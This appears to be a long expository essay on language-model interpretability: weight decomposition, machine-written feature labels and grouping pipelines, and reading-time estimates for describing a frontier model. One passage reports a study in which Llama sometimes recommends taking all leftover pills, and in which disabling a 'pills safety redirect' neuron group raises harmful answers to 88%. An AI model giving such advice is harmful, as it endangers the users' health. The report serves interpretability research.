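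A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether individual weights have meanings. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights did, far more than in ordinary models. It may therefore be possible to describe at least these networks weight by weight.

### Taking apart the matrices of an ordinary language model

In 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire and their collaborators decomposed nearly all the layers' weights in an ordinary language model, without making it sparse first (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. They left out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of the total. The remaining 28 million weights, in 24 matrices, do the processing.

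The method writes each matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$, to its output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains the reason for this approach: if training stores a model's mechanisms in its weights, researchers should look for them there. These parts add up to the model's own weight matrices, whereas an activation dictionary describes what the model represents.

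A second network estimates which parts matter on each token. A part counts as unimportant only if the researchers can remove it, wholly or partly and in any combination with other unimportant parts, without much change in the output. During training, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging combinations. This requirement makes the method less likely to split one general mechanism into many narrow copies. If it made a hundred copies and marked only one as important on each token, the test would switch on many of the others, and their combined output would be far too large.

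The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 mattered often enough to count as alive. On average, 205 were important at each position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the experiment with room for half, twice and four times as many parts, and the results are the clearest case so far of a count that stays roughly constant as the room grows. By a slightly different test, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were alive every time, while the number of alive transcoder features on the same model kept growing with the size of the dictionary.

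The parts are also compact. A part from an attention matrix takes 1,536 numbers to write down, and one from an MLP matrix takes 3,840. All 9,972 parts together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the 28 million weights they describe. By comparison, the 4,096-feature dictionary for Anthropic's one-layer model held 32 times as many numbers as the model's MLP block.

Attention, which the global weights leave out, also becomes easier to list. The second layer has 15 alive parts that help compute queries and 48 that help compute keys. They form 720 query-key pairs, which are the same for every prompt, although their effect varies with the head and the distance between tokens. One pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens across several heads.

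However, the model rebuilt from these parts is less accurate than the original. With every part switched on, it predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the parts marked as important on each token, it matches the original after about 12% of its training. A deliberate search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal ruined the output. The decomposition is therefore incomplete, and a more accurate one might need more parts.

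A list of parts is far from an explanation of the computation. Nearly 10,000 parts form about 99 million ordered pairs, and many of the parts interact through the nonlinear MLP neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a few behaviours by hand. They hope to combine explanations of single outputs into broader accounts and eventually into a complete one, but don't know whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that.

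### Scaling the ratios up

The decomposition found about one part for every 2,800 weights, but that ratio may not hold in a larger model. A model ten times as wide has a hundred times as many weights in its matrices, and each part takes ten times as many numbers to describe. If the ratio stayed the same, the larger model would have a hundred times as many parts. If instead the parts together took about as many numbers as the matrices, as they do here, it would have only ten times as many. The number of parts could also depend mainly on how much the model has learned, in which case neither rule would hold.

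The savings in modular addition are even less likely to carry over to a whole language model. A short rule generates all the answers, so a short description was possible. No rule generates the names of the streets in London, so a description of what a model has stored about them has to list them in some form. Even a short rule doesn't ensure a short description, as the 2,931 features for ordinary addition show. Gao and colleagues expect extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models even if their method works, and say that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

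Decomposing several models of different sizes to the same accuracy would show how the number of parts grows with model size. The 67-million-weight model provides only one data point. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a version of the method for larger models, in which each part reads one feature and writes another.

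## Having machines write the description: what it costs and what is left to read

Labeling 30 million features by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models write the labels. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages that activated a neuron and wrote a phrase describing what they had in common. A second step used only that phrase to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations.

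GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, but its scores rose when the researchers had it think of counterexamples and revise them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the method also did worse on larger models, perhaps because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these explanations more strictly. If "names of months" explains a neuron, the neuron should fire on every mention of a month and on nothing else, and changing the neuron should change how the model handles months. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates in predicting when neurons fire, and little or no success in predicting the effects of changing them.

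Neurons are hard to explain partly because they often mix several meanings. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline to explain the features of sparse autoencoders instead. They also introduced five methods for scoring explanations, which cost less to run than earlier ones. One method changes a feature's activity and scores how interpretable the effect is, which accounts for some features that the other methods miss.

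All these systems write an explanation once and then score it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) instead have a language model propose competing explanations for a feature, write prompts that should tell them apart, and revise the explanations. They report sharper explanations than one-shot labels on Google's Gemma 2 models and on neurons of weight-sparse transformers, but the method needs more calls to the model for each feature.

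### The price of a label

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives enough detail to work out a price per feature. Its pipeline uses GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to describe every feature in a pruned attribution graph and then sort the features into supernodes. A graph of about 585 features takes 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens, which cost about $0.60, or a tenth of a cent per feature with the sorting included. Graphs of 40 to 80 features take 34,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens, which cost about $0.05, roughly the same rate per feature.

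In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that a simulation test, which checks an explanation token by token, would have cost 12.5 to 25 cents per feature for a single passage. The newer pipeline's price of a tenth of a cent covers only writing the explanation, so checking every label that strictly would cost much more.

Patel and colleagues checked their descriptions with two quicker tests. In the first, a language model was given the evidence about a feature and asked to pick its description out of ten. It was right 79.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so about one description in five was too vague or too wrong to be told apart from nine others. In the second, the model was given a description and ten passages and asked to pick the five that activate the feature. It found 85.4% of them, against 50% for guessing.

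### Three phases of grouping

In circuit tracing, sorting a graph's features into supernodes takes a person one to two hours. Patel and colleagues automated this step for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, using the transcoders from Gemma Scope. GPT-5 mini does the sorting, using only the features' written descriptions, the prompt, and Gemma's three most likely next tokens.

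In the first phase, it receives the 50 features with the most influence on the output, sorts them into named groups, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant. In the second phase, it takes the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each one to an existing group or leaves it out, only rarely starting a new group. In the last phase, GPT-5 mini reviews the whole result, drops groups unrelated to the prompt, merges equivalent ones, and moves misplaced features.

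The researchers' instructions determine much of what a reader will see. They limit names to five words, almost always exclude features for grammar and punctuation, and require a group that represents Texas to be separate from one that makes the model say "Texas". How finely features are grouped depends on the prompt. For the question about Dallas, the neighbouring Southern states might share a group while Texas has its own.

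### Comparison with human annotators

People had already made supernodes by hand for 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on the same graphs and had a language model judge both sets of supernodes. In the first test, the judge read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the second, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

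| | Features grouped | Groups | Feature test | Passage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, 200 most influential features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Pipeline, all features, no third phase | 250.1 | 11.1 | 92.3% | 82.1% |
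| Random groups | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |

Judge models from Google and Anthropic ranked the human and machine groups in nearly the same order as GPT-5 mini did, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5 mini grading its own output.

The feature test may overstate the full pipeline's advantage, though, because the test's nine wrong options are features left out of every group. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, and many of the hundreds they left out might fit a group's description just as well. The full pipeline processes every feature and groups the ones that fit, so its leftovers are easy to rule out. This could explain why the score jumps only when the pipeline is given all the features. But the passage test draws on the same leftovers, and there the full pipeline scores barely higher than people do. The safest conclusion is that the machine's groups are about as coherent as the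 human ones.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline finds a step that is known to be there. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the third they were missing from the pruned graph. Suppressing the state and country groups made the correct answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely, so the groups take part in the computation.

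### From a thousand graphs to two

At five cents a graph, researchers can look for mechanisms without knowing in advance what to look for. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia and used the pipeline to annotate the graph for each next word. GPT-5.4, a larger model, then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including whether the graph contained a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer and whether the mechanism differed from what an informed person would expect. People read the 10 graphs selected using these ratings and found two interesting.

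One of the two was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The sentence doesn't mention water, but groups for rivers and streams were active. When the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. The other was for a sentence about a film that won the Academy Award for "Best ...". Each likely award category had its own group, and these groups were all active at once.

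Annotating the 1,000 graphs by machine would cost about $50 at the rate for small graphs, excluding the computation of the graphs and the ratings. A person would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to annotate them by hand, or half to a full working year. Reading ten takes 10 to 20 hours at the usual pace, and probably less if the groups already exist.

This saves work by leaving the other 990 graphs unread, and nobody knows how many of those were interesting. Patel and colleagues had also filtered the prompts. They kept only places where Gemma's top prediction was the right word, its confidence was at most 80%, and the word was neither a function word nor a fragment. Only a few percent of the candidates passed. This is a sensible way to search for surprises, but an exhaustive description would have to include the dull graphs too.

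### Grouping features by what they do

A description based on a feature's strongest examples covers its behaviour across all kinds of text, but the feature may play a different role on one prompt. Two other systems group features by how they behave on related prompts.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, revised a method that Birardi first presented in November 2025. A language model writes four or five short sentences related to the prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records where in each sentence a feature is most active, and fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles: responding to a particular word, responding to a family of related words, responding to a relationship, or making the model under study say a word. Features with the same role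 and name form a supernode.

The probes can correct an impression formed from a single prompt. On the Dallas prompt, one feature fires on the word "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it fires on "is", "the" and "as", and it fires most strongly right before the word "capital", so the rules label it "say capital". Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can find the threshold that led to the label and change it.

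To test their groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for one state, amplified those for a second, and checked whether Gemma's continuation now contained the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 ordered pairs of states. Doing the same with random features from the same layers worked for 0.7%, and with the features that had the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, for 4.2%. Swapping groups worked 77.8% of the time for book authors, 41.7% for company founders, and 18.9% for painters' first names.

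These rates count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at whatever strength a search found. When all three kinds of group (city, state and capital) were changed at one fixed strength, the rate for states was 31.5%. The comparison with random features used a similar search, so the labels clearly pick out something real. But a reader can't tell from the labels in advance which groups to change, or by how much.

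*ADAG*, from April 2026, works on plain neurons. For each prompt in a set, it calculates how much every input token contributed to a neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Two neurons belong together if they resemble each other on both counts. Let $a$ be the similarity of their inputs and $c$ the similarity of their outputs on one prompt, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is the harmonic mean

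$$s = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

averaged over the prompts in which both neurons appear. If two neurons respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but have almost unrelated effects ($c = 0.1$), an ordinary average would give 0.5 and this one gives 0.18. The formula thus keeps neurons that push the answer in opposite directions out of the same group.

An expert and a language model each described eight groups that people had picked out for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Another model then used the descriptions to predict the groups' inputs and outputs. For inputs, the predictions had an average correlation with the true values of 0.78 using the expert's descriptions and 0.77 using the language model's. For outputs, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.81. However, the language model had 20 attempts at each description, and only the best one counted.

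The ADAG team also studied a prompt in which a user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. The prompt sometimes leads Llama to recommend taking all of them at once. Their program sorted the neurons involved into 20 labeled groups. A person reading the labels could have guessed that one group, 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect", was worth testing. When the researchers switched it off, the share of harmful answers rose from 28% to 88%, although a fifth of the answers became incoherent.

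| | Groups features by | Units and model | Number of groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Written descriptions | Transcoder features, Gemma 2 2B | About 8 per graph | Known middle step found on 97 of 100 prompts |
| Birardi and Paulo | Responses to 4–5 probe sentences | Cross-layer transcoder features, Gemma 2 2B | 8 for the Dallas graph | Answers swapped for 19–78% of pairs, depending on the subject |
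| *ADAG* | Effects of inputs on neurons and of neurons on outputs | Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 64 for all the questions about state capitals | Descriptions as good as an expert's for inputs, better for outputs |

The 64 groups in the last row are shared across a whole family of questions, whereas the other two systems make new groups for every graph. Sharing groups saves text when the prompts are alike, but it also means that the graph for Dallas contains groups with names like "Iowa Cedar Rapids", most of which hardly affect the answer. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, just as they choose the size of a dictionary, so the number 64 doesn't measure how many steps the model uses.

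The choice of starting units also matters. When Patel and colleagues tried their pipeline on Gemma's neurons, GPT-5 mini assigned only 21.6% of them to a group, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features on the same prompts. For a question about Burlington, the neuron groups didn't include one for Vermont. Descriptions based on examples may suit neurons badly. The ADAG team found that beyond Llama's first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explain less and less of why a neuron fires.

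None of these systems has been tested on anything like a frontier model doing realistic work. The ADAG team repeated its analysis of capitals on a model with 32 billion parameters, but most of the evidence comes from models with 2 and 8 billion. The prompts are only a sentence or two long, and most call for a single fact. Birardi and Paulo also had to add a list of French function words before their rules worked on a French prompt.

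### Coherent labels that explain nothing

Machine-written labels can score well and still leave out much of how a model does arithmetic. Circuit tracing by hand had found separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see whether its labels would reveal the same paths.

Only 12 of the 1,885 group names, fewer than one in a hundred, named a step of the calculation. Another 1,228 just named a token in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 542 amounted to "say a number". For 60 + 90, the groups had names like "year digits" and "digits and currency", because in ordinary text those features are most active on years and prices.

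Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge picked the right feature out of ten 87% of the time and the right passages 70% of the time. The groups were coherent, and their names matched the text that activates them. The tests measure how easily a label can be matched to its examples. Leaving out how the model adds doesn't make a label harder to match, so the tests can't detect that these labels omit it.

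The third phase of grouping shows the same weakness on ordinary prompts. It removes about 43 features and three groups from the average graph, and both scores rise slightly. Some of what it removes is surely clutter, but a score that improves when features are removed can't measure completeness.

### What gets cheaper and what gets shorter

Patel and colleagues ask for a description of 10 to 35 words for each feature. A graph of 585 features therefore comes with 6,000 to 20,000 words of description, or 12 to 40 pages, at a total cost of 60 cents. A person would actually read only about eight group names of up to five words each, or about 40 words at most.

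Most of that reduction comes from losing detail. The eight groups hold about 207 features and leave out about 380 others. Within a group, about 25 features share a single name, and the summary omits whatever distinguished them. The reader can look at a group's members, but then has to read the longer text.

A longer description of the Dallas graph scored higher on both completeness and replacement. On Neuronpedia, a human annotator had sorted 21 of the graph's features into five groups, which scored 0.70 and 0.30 respectively. Birardi and Paulo's program sorted 458 features, about 22 times as many, into eight groups and reached 0.83 and 0.53. Nearly half of the influence from prompt to answer still passed outside the program's groups. The shorter description was almost as good for the narrower purpose of making Gemma answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states. The human's groups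 succeeded for 38 states and the program's for 40.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form feature labels with a small structured language. The resulting descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, and they helped people form an accurate idea of what a feature does. This shortens each entry but doesn't reduce the number of entries. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents make entries longer, because they record the tests behind each explanation so that a person can audit it.

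Describing all 30 million features in the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $30,000 at a tenth of a cent per feature. The descriptions would total between 300 million and a billion words, at 10 to 35 words each. If the price of GPT-5 mini fell to a hundredth of its current level, the cost would drop to $300, but the number of words to read would stay the same.

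## Extrapolating to a whole frontier model, and to human reading time

A person can read only a limited number of machine-written labels, however little they cost to produce. Reading time also provides a common unit for comparing descriptions as different as a list of features, a stack of attribution graphs and a store of facts. Nobody has measured how long any of these would take to read for a frontier model, so any total has to be calculated from published counts and reading speeds, with assumptions where data is missing.

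### The reading budget

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Fiction goes slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. A working year of 2,000 hours therefore has room for

$$238 \times 60 \times 2{,}000 \approx 28.6 \text{ million words}$$

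and a 40-year career for about 1.1 billion. This assumes someone who reads for every working hour and never goes back over a sentence. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so choosing a different reader changes the totals by little more than a third.

For comparison, English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in early 2024, according to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Reading all of it would take about four careers.

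### A list of features

Patel and colleagues ask for 10 to 35 words per feature, so 20 words is a reasonable assumption for the length of a label. The table gives the time one person would need to read a 20-word label for every feature, and the time they would need to inspect each feature for five minutes. The five minutes is also an assumption.

| Features | Where the number comes from | Reading 20 words each | Inspecting each for five minutes |
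|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Alive features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | 8 working years | 500 working years |
| 30 million | Dictionary for all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21 working years | 1,250 working years |
| 1 billion | Extrapolation from the Sonnet dictionaries | 700 working years | 42,000 working years |

The two smaller numbers come from the real but incomplete dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues, and the billion follows from the frequency rule. A billion labels of 20 words each would total 20 billion words, roughly the length Allen-Zhu and Li estimate for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

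Reading a 20-word label takes five seconds and tells the reader roughly what a feature is about, but checking the label against the feature's weaker activations takes longer. One of Sonnet's features, for example, responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly to repair manuals explaining which hole a part goes through. Checking the label for a feature like that may take more than five minutes.

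A team of 1,000 people could read the billion labels in about eight months, or inspect all the features in 42 years. But each member would know only a thousandth of the model. Suppose each member wrote a report on their million features, and everyone then spent a year reading all the reports. Each report could be at most about 28,600 words, or one word for every 35 features.

### Adding the connections

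The labels don't describe how the features interact. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs in which one could influence the other. At one second per pair, reading them would take one person 69 billion working years and the team 69 million. Because the features are divided among the team, no member would have studied both features in 999 out of 1,000 pairs.

Most pairs presumably matter too little to be worth reading. To exclude them, we would need to know how many important connections a typical feature has, and nobody has measured that for a whole model. The pruned graph for a 20-token prompt has about 470 nodes and 11,000 edges, or about 23 edges per node. If the same ratio held for a whole model, a billion features would have 23 billion connections. At five words each, these would take about 4,000 years to read.

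However, a feature may use different connections on different prompts, so 23 could be far too low. With connections included, the total reading time is between thousands and billions of years, which is too wide a range to count as an estimate.

### One reasoning trace

One can also estimate the size of a description from the text the model writes. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or working text, before they answer. Describing one trace requires an attribution graph for each token.

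| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 10,000 tokens | Assumed |
| Human time per graph | 1–2 hours | Researchers' impression, on short prompts |
| Groups in a machine-annotated graph | 8.3 | Average over 15 graphs of a 2-billion-parameter model |
| Words per group name | 5 | Upper limit in the pipeline's instructions |

At 1–2 hours per token, one person would need 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or 5–10 working years, to read the graphs for the whole trace. A team of 1,000 would need 10 to 20 hours, with each member reading ten graphs. If a machine does the grouping and a person reads only the group names, at about 41.5 words per token, the whole trace takes about 29 hours. Reading the text of the trace itself takes half an hour, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

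The estimate of 5–10 years is probably too low, even for one trace. Lindsey and colleagues report success on about one prompt in four, and at that rate the reader would understand only about 2,500 of the 10,000 graphs. The trace is also far longer than their prompts. At 235 active features per token, a graph for the last token of the trace would have 2.35 million active features and about 1.4 trillion possible edges before pruning, compared with 5.5 million possible edges for a 20-token prompt. No one has published reading times for graphs of that size, and it is unclear whether the pruned graph would be larger than the usual few hundred nodes.

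### Why the hours cannot simply be multiplied

At 1–2 hours per token, one person would need between 500,000 and a million years to read the graphs for a billion tokens (100,000 such traces). That estimate is right only if every graph is new to the reader. Someone who has spent two hours on the graph for Dallas and Austin will spend much less time on the one for Oakland and Sacramento, because the steps are the same.

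Let $T$ be the number of tokens to explain and $D(T)$ the number of different mechanisms behind them. If a new mechanism takes $h_{\text{new}}$ hours to understand and a familiar one takes $h_{\text{old}}$ hours to recognise, the total is

$$H(T) = h_{\text{new}}\,D(T) + h_{\text{old}}\,\big(T - D(T)\big)$$

No published study seems to have measured $D(T)$, but vocabulary growth offers a rough analogy. According to Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text grows roughly as the square root of the text's length. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a law of this kind for artificial languages with random grammars. The number of different grammatical rules used in these languages also grows as a power of the text's length, and a rule is arguably closer to a mechanism than a word is. The paper also cites an analysis of large real texts, in which the exponent never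 rose as the texts got longer.

The next table shows how much the exponent $b$ would matter if $D(T) = T^b$ and each new mechanism took 1–2 hours. All the values are calculated, and the exponents are only illustrations.

| Exponent $b$ | 10,000 tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every graph is new) | 5–10 years | 500,000–1,000,000 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8–1.6 years | 8,000–16,000 years |
| 0.5 (as for words) | 100–200 hours | 16–32 years |

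These times leave out the time spent recognising familiar mechanisms. If recognising one takes as long as reading its machine-made labels, about ten seconds, this adds about 1,450 years for a billion tokens. With an exponent of one half, the reader would spend nearly all of the time confirming that graphs are familiar. Recurrence therefore shortens the work to a human scale only if a machine can recognise familiar mechanisms reliably enough that nobody has to check the results.

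### How often mechanisms recur

The most direct evidence comes from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They took six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task in five models. Each circuit consisted of the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. They then collected the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits, and asked how much of a typical circuit this common set covers. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, $S$ is the common set and $n$ is the number of examples,

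$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Median reuse was 88.6% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. In a preliminary test on one model, reuse of sparse autoencoder features was only slightly higher than for neurons.

Neither the measure for heads and blocks nor the one for neurons can replace $D(T)$. Under the first, hardly any example needs its own explanation, while under the second almost all do. The heads and blocks recur because most of them take part in everything. Switching off another task's circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much as switching off the task's own circuit, so finding the same blocks again doesn't show that the model is doing the same thing.

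The figure for neurons probably understates recurrence. The models have 230,000 to 350,000 neurons, so a circuit with 10% of them includes at least 23,000, many of which may contribute little. The few neurons that recurred were important, since removing them reduced accuracy, as a percentage of its normal level, by about 51 points more than removing the same number of random neurons.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar pattern for features. It traced how models build up concepts such as toxicity and sentiment until a simple classifier can read them from the activations. The graphs for 100 prompts differed at the edges, but the features that best predicted the classifier's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

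Two graphs can also differ even when the model does the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The researchers used sequences of common tokens, rare tokens and tokens from two frequency bands in between, plus a mixed sample. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five small models, for a total of 75. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger.

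Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. Counting each of the 75 diagrams as a separate mechanism would therefore give far too many mechanisms.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. The tests distinguished between the two. But they don't cover differences between features inside a block, which is the level at which attribution graphs work.

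A task can involve more than one mechanism, and it is unclear how many to count. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for such sentences fall into two clusters, depending on which name comes first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studied larger models from the Qwen and Llama families and found both name orders in one cluster, while passive sentences largely formed another. It also found that in Llama, sums phrased as "how much is" formed their own cluster. The two papers' results may differ because the models differ or because the methods separate clusters differently.

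The method affects which circuits are found. Li and Subramani estimated each unit's influence in two ways, and for heads and blocks, the resulting circuits for one task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 (the share of units in either circuit that are in both). With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A count of distinct circuits could therefore change more with the method than with the task.

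To correct the multiplication, researchers would need prompts sampled in proportion to how often people ask them, and a fixed rule for calling two mechanisms the same. Makou and colleagues' approach is a good candidate for the rule because it tests whether one circuit can perform the other's task. The test must include only the connections in each circuit. Also keeping the other outgoing connections of the circuit's parts raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

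With such a rule, they could plot the number of new mechanisms against tokens over several orders of magnitude and see whether the curve flattens. Finally, someone would have to time people reading both new and familiar graphs. The existing estimate of 1–2 hours is an impression of how long a new graph takes, and doesn't cover familiar ones.

### How much a model can store

The third approach is to estimate how much information the weights can hold, without using features or graphs. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

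Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a city of work that followed from the employer. Because the researchers chose the values at random from lists of known length, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies held. Apart from the name, one person amounts to

$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 48 \text{ bits}$$

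for the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. From the accuracy of a trained model's predictions, they then calculated the fewest bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per parameter, across models of different shapes and sizes. A person thus takes up about 24 parameters. The models had not just memorised sentences, since they could also answer questions about the facts.

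The models had to encounter each fact about 1,000 times during training, in varying words, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 encounters, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 binary digits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Junk text reduced capacity the most. When it made up seven-eighths of the training text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the start of useful text with a special token raised this to a half.

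Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed anything a model could learn as a general pattern. They trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token holds 11 bits, so each sequence holds 704. The amount memorised is the information in the sequences minus what is still needed to specify them with the model's help:

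$$\text{memorised bits} = N \times 64 \times \log_2 2048 \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sequences and $p_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability the trained model gives to sequence $x_i$. As the researchers added sequences, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the number of binary digits used to store each parameter raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

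*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later used random labels in a similar experiment and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter, so the constant evidently depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues also tested capacity only in models of up to 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion parameters is a 50,000-fold extrapolation.

### From bits to words

To convert bits into reading time, we need to know how much information a word can carry. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) reports an average of 5.3 bits per word across several languages. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) cites Claude Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and later values up to 1.46. At six characters per word, including the space, Shannon's range gives 3.6 to 7.8 bits per word. Six bits per English word is a round number within that range.

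For a trillion parameters at 2 bits each, the reading time is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{6 \text{ bits per word} \times 28.6 \times 10^{6} \text{ words per year}} \approx 12{,}000 \text{ working years}$$

| Bits per parameter | Measured with | Words for a trillion parameters | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Random labels | 130 billion | 4,600 |
| 1 | Invented biographies, 100 encounters per fact | 167 billion | 5,800 |
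| 2 | Invented biographies, 1,000 encounters per fact | 333 billion | 12,000 |
| 3.6 | Random sequences of tokens | 600 billion | 21,000 |

A team of 1,000 could read the 333 to 600 billion words in 12 to 21 years. But that word count assumes six bits per word, which requires every choice of wording to convey something about the model. Ordinary prose conveys much less per word. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biographies takes 54 words to convey 48 bits. They also believe that the 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, one person's reading time would increase from between 12,000 and 21,000 years to roughly 100,000 to 180,000 years.

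### What the capacity figures do not bound

Both experiments measure how much a model can hold, which may differ from how much a particular model does hold. A frontier model has probably filled its capacity. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what it could store at 3.6 bits per parameter. In their experiments on real text, models memorised passages until they were full, then began to replace them with general patterns. Some of the capacity therefore goes to grammar, arithmetic and other skills, and nobody knows how many words it would take to describe these skills.

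The totals are also a minimum only for a lossless account, which would let a reader recover everything stored. A model with 2 trillion bits of capacity could be in any of $2^{2\,000\,000\,000\,000}$ states, and telling them all apart takes 2 trillion bits for almost every state. A summary that gives only the gist can be much shorter.

A lossless account can also be short if the reader already has the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store everything in Wikipedia and the textbooks. Written out at six bits per word, its 14 billion bits would take 82 years to read. A reader who has the encyclopedia could instead read "it stores this encyclopedia" in about a second and look up the rest.

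It works less well when the model's knowledge has gaps. Suppose the model knows 90% of the facts in the encyclopedia, and each fact holds 8 bits. A list of the facts it knows, without their content, needs

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per fact}$$

if the gaps are scattered at random. That is about a seventeenth of the full 8 bits. If the account must also give the model's wrong answer for each gap, it needs up to another 0.8 bits per fact on average, and the saving shrinks to a factor of six.

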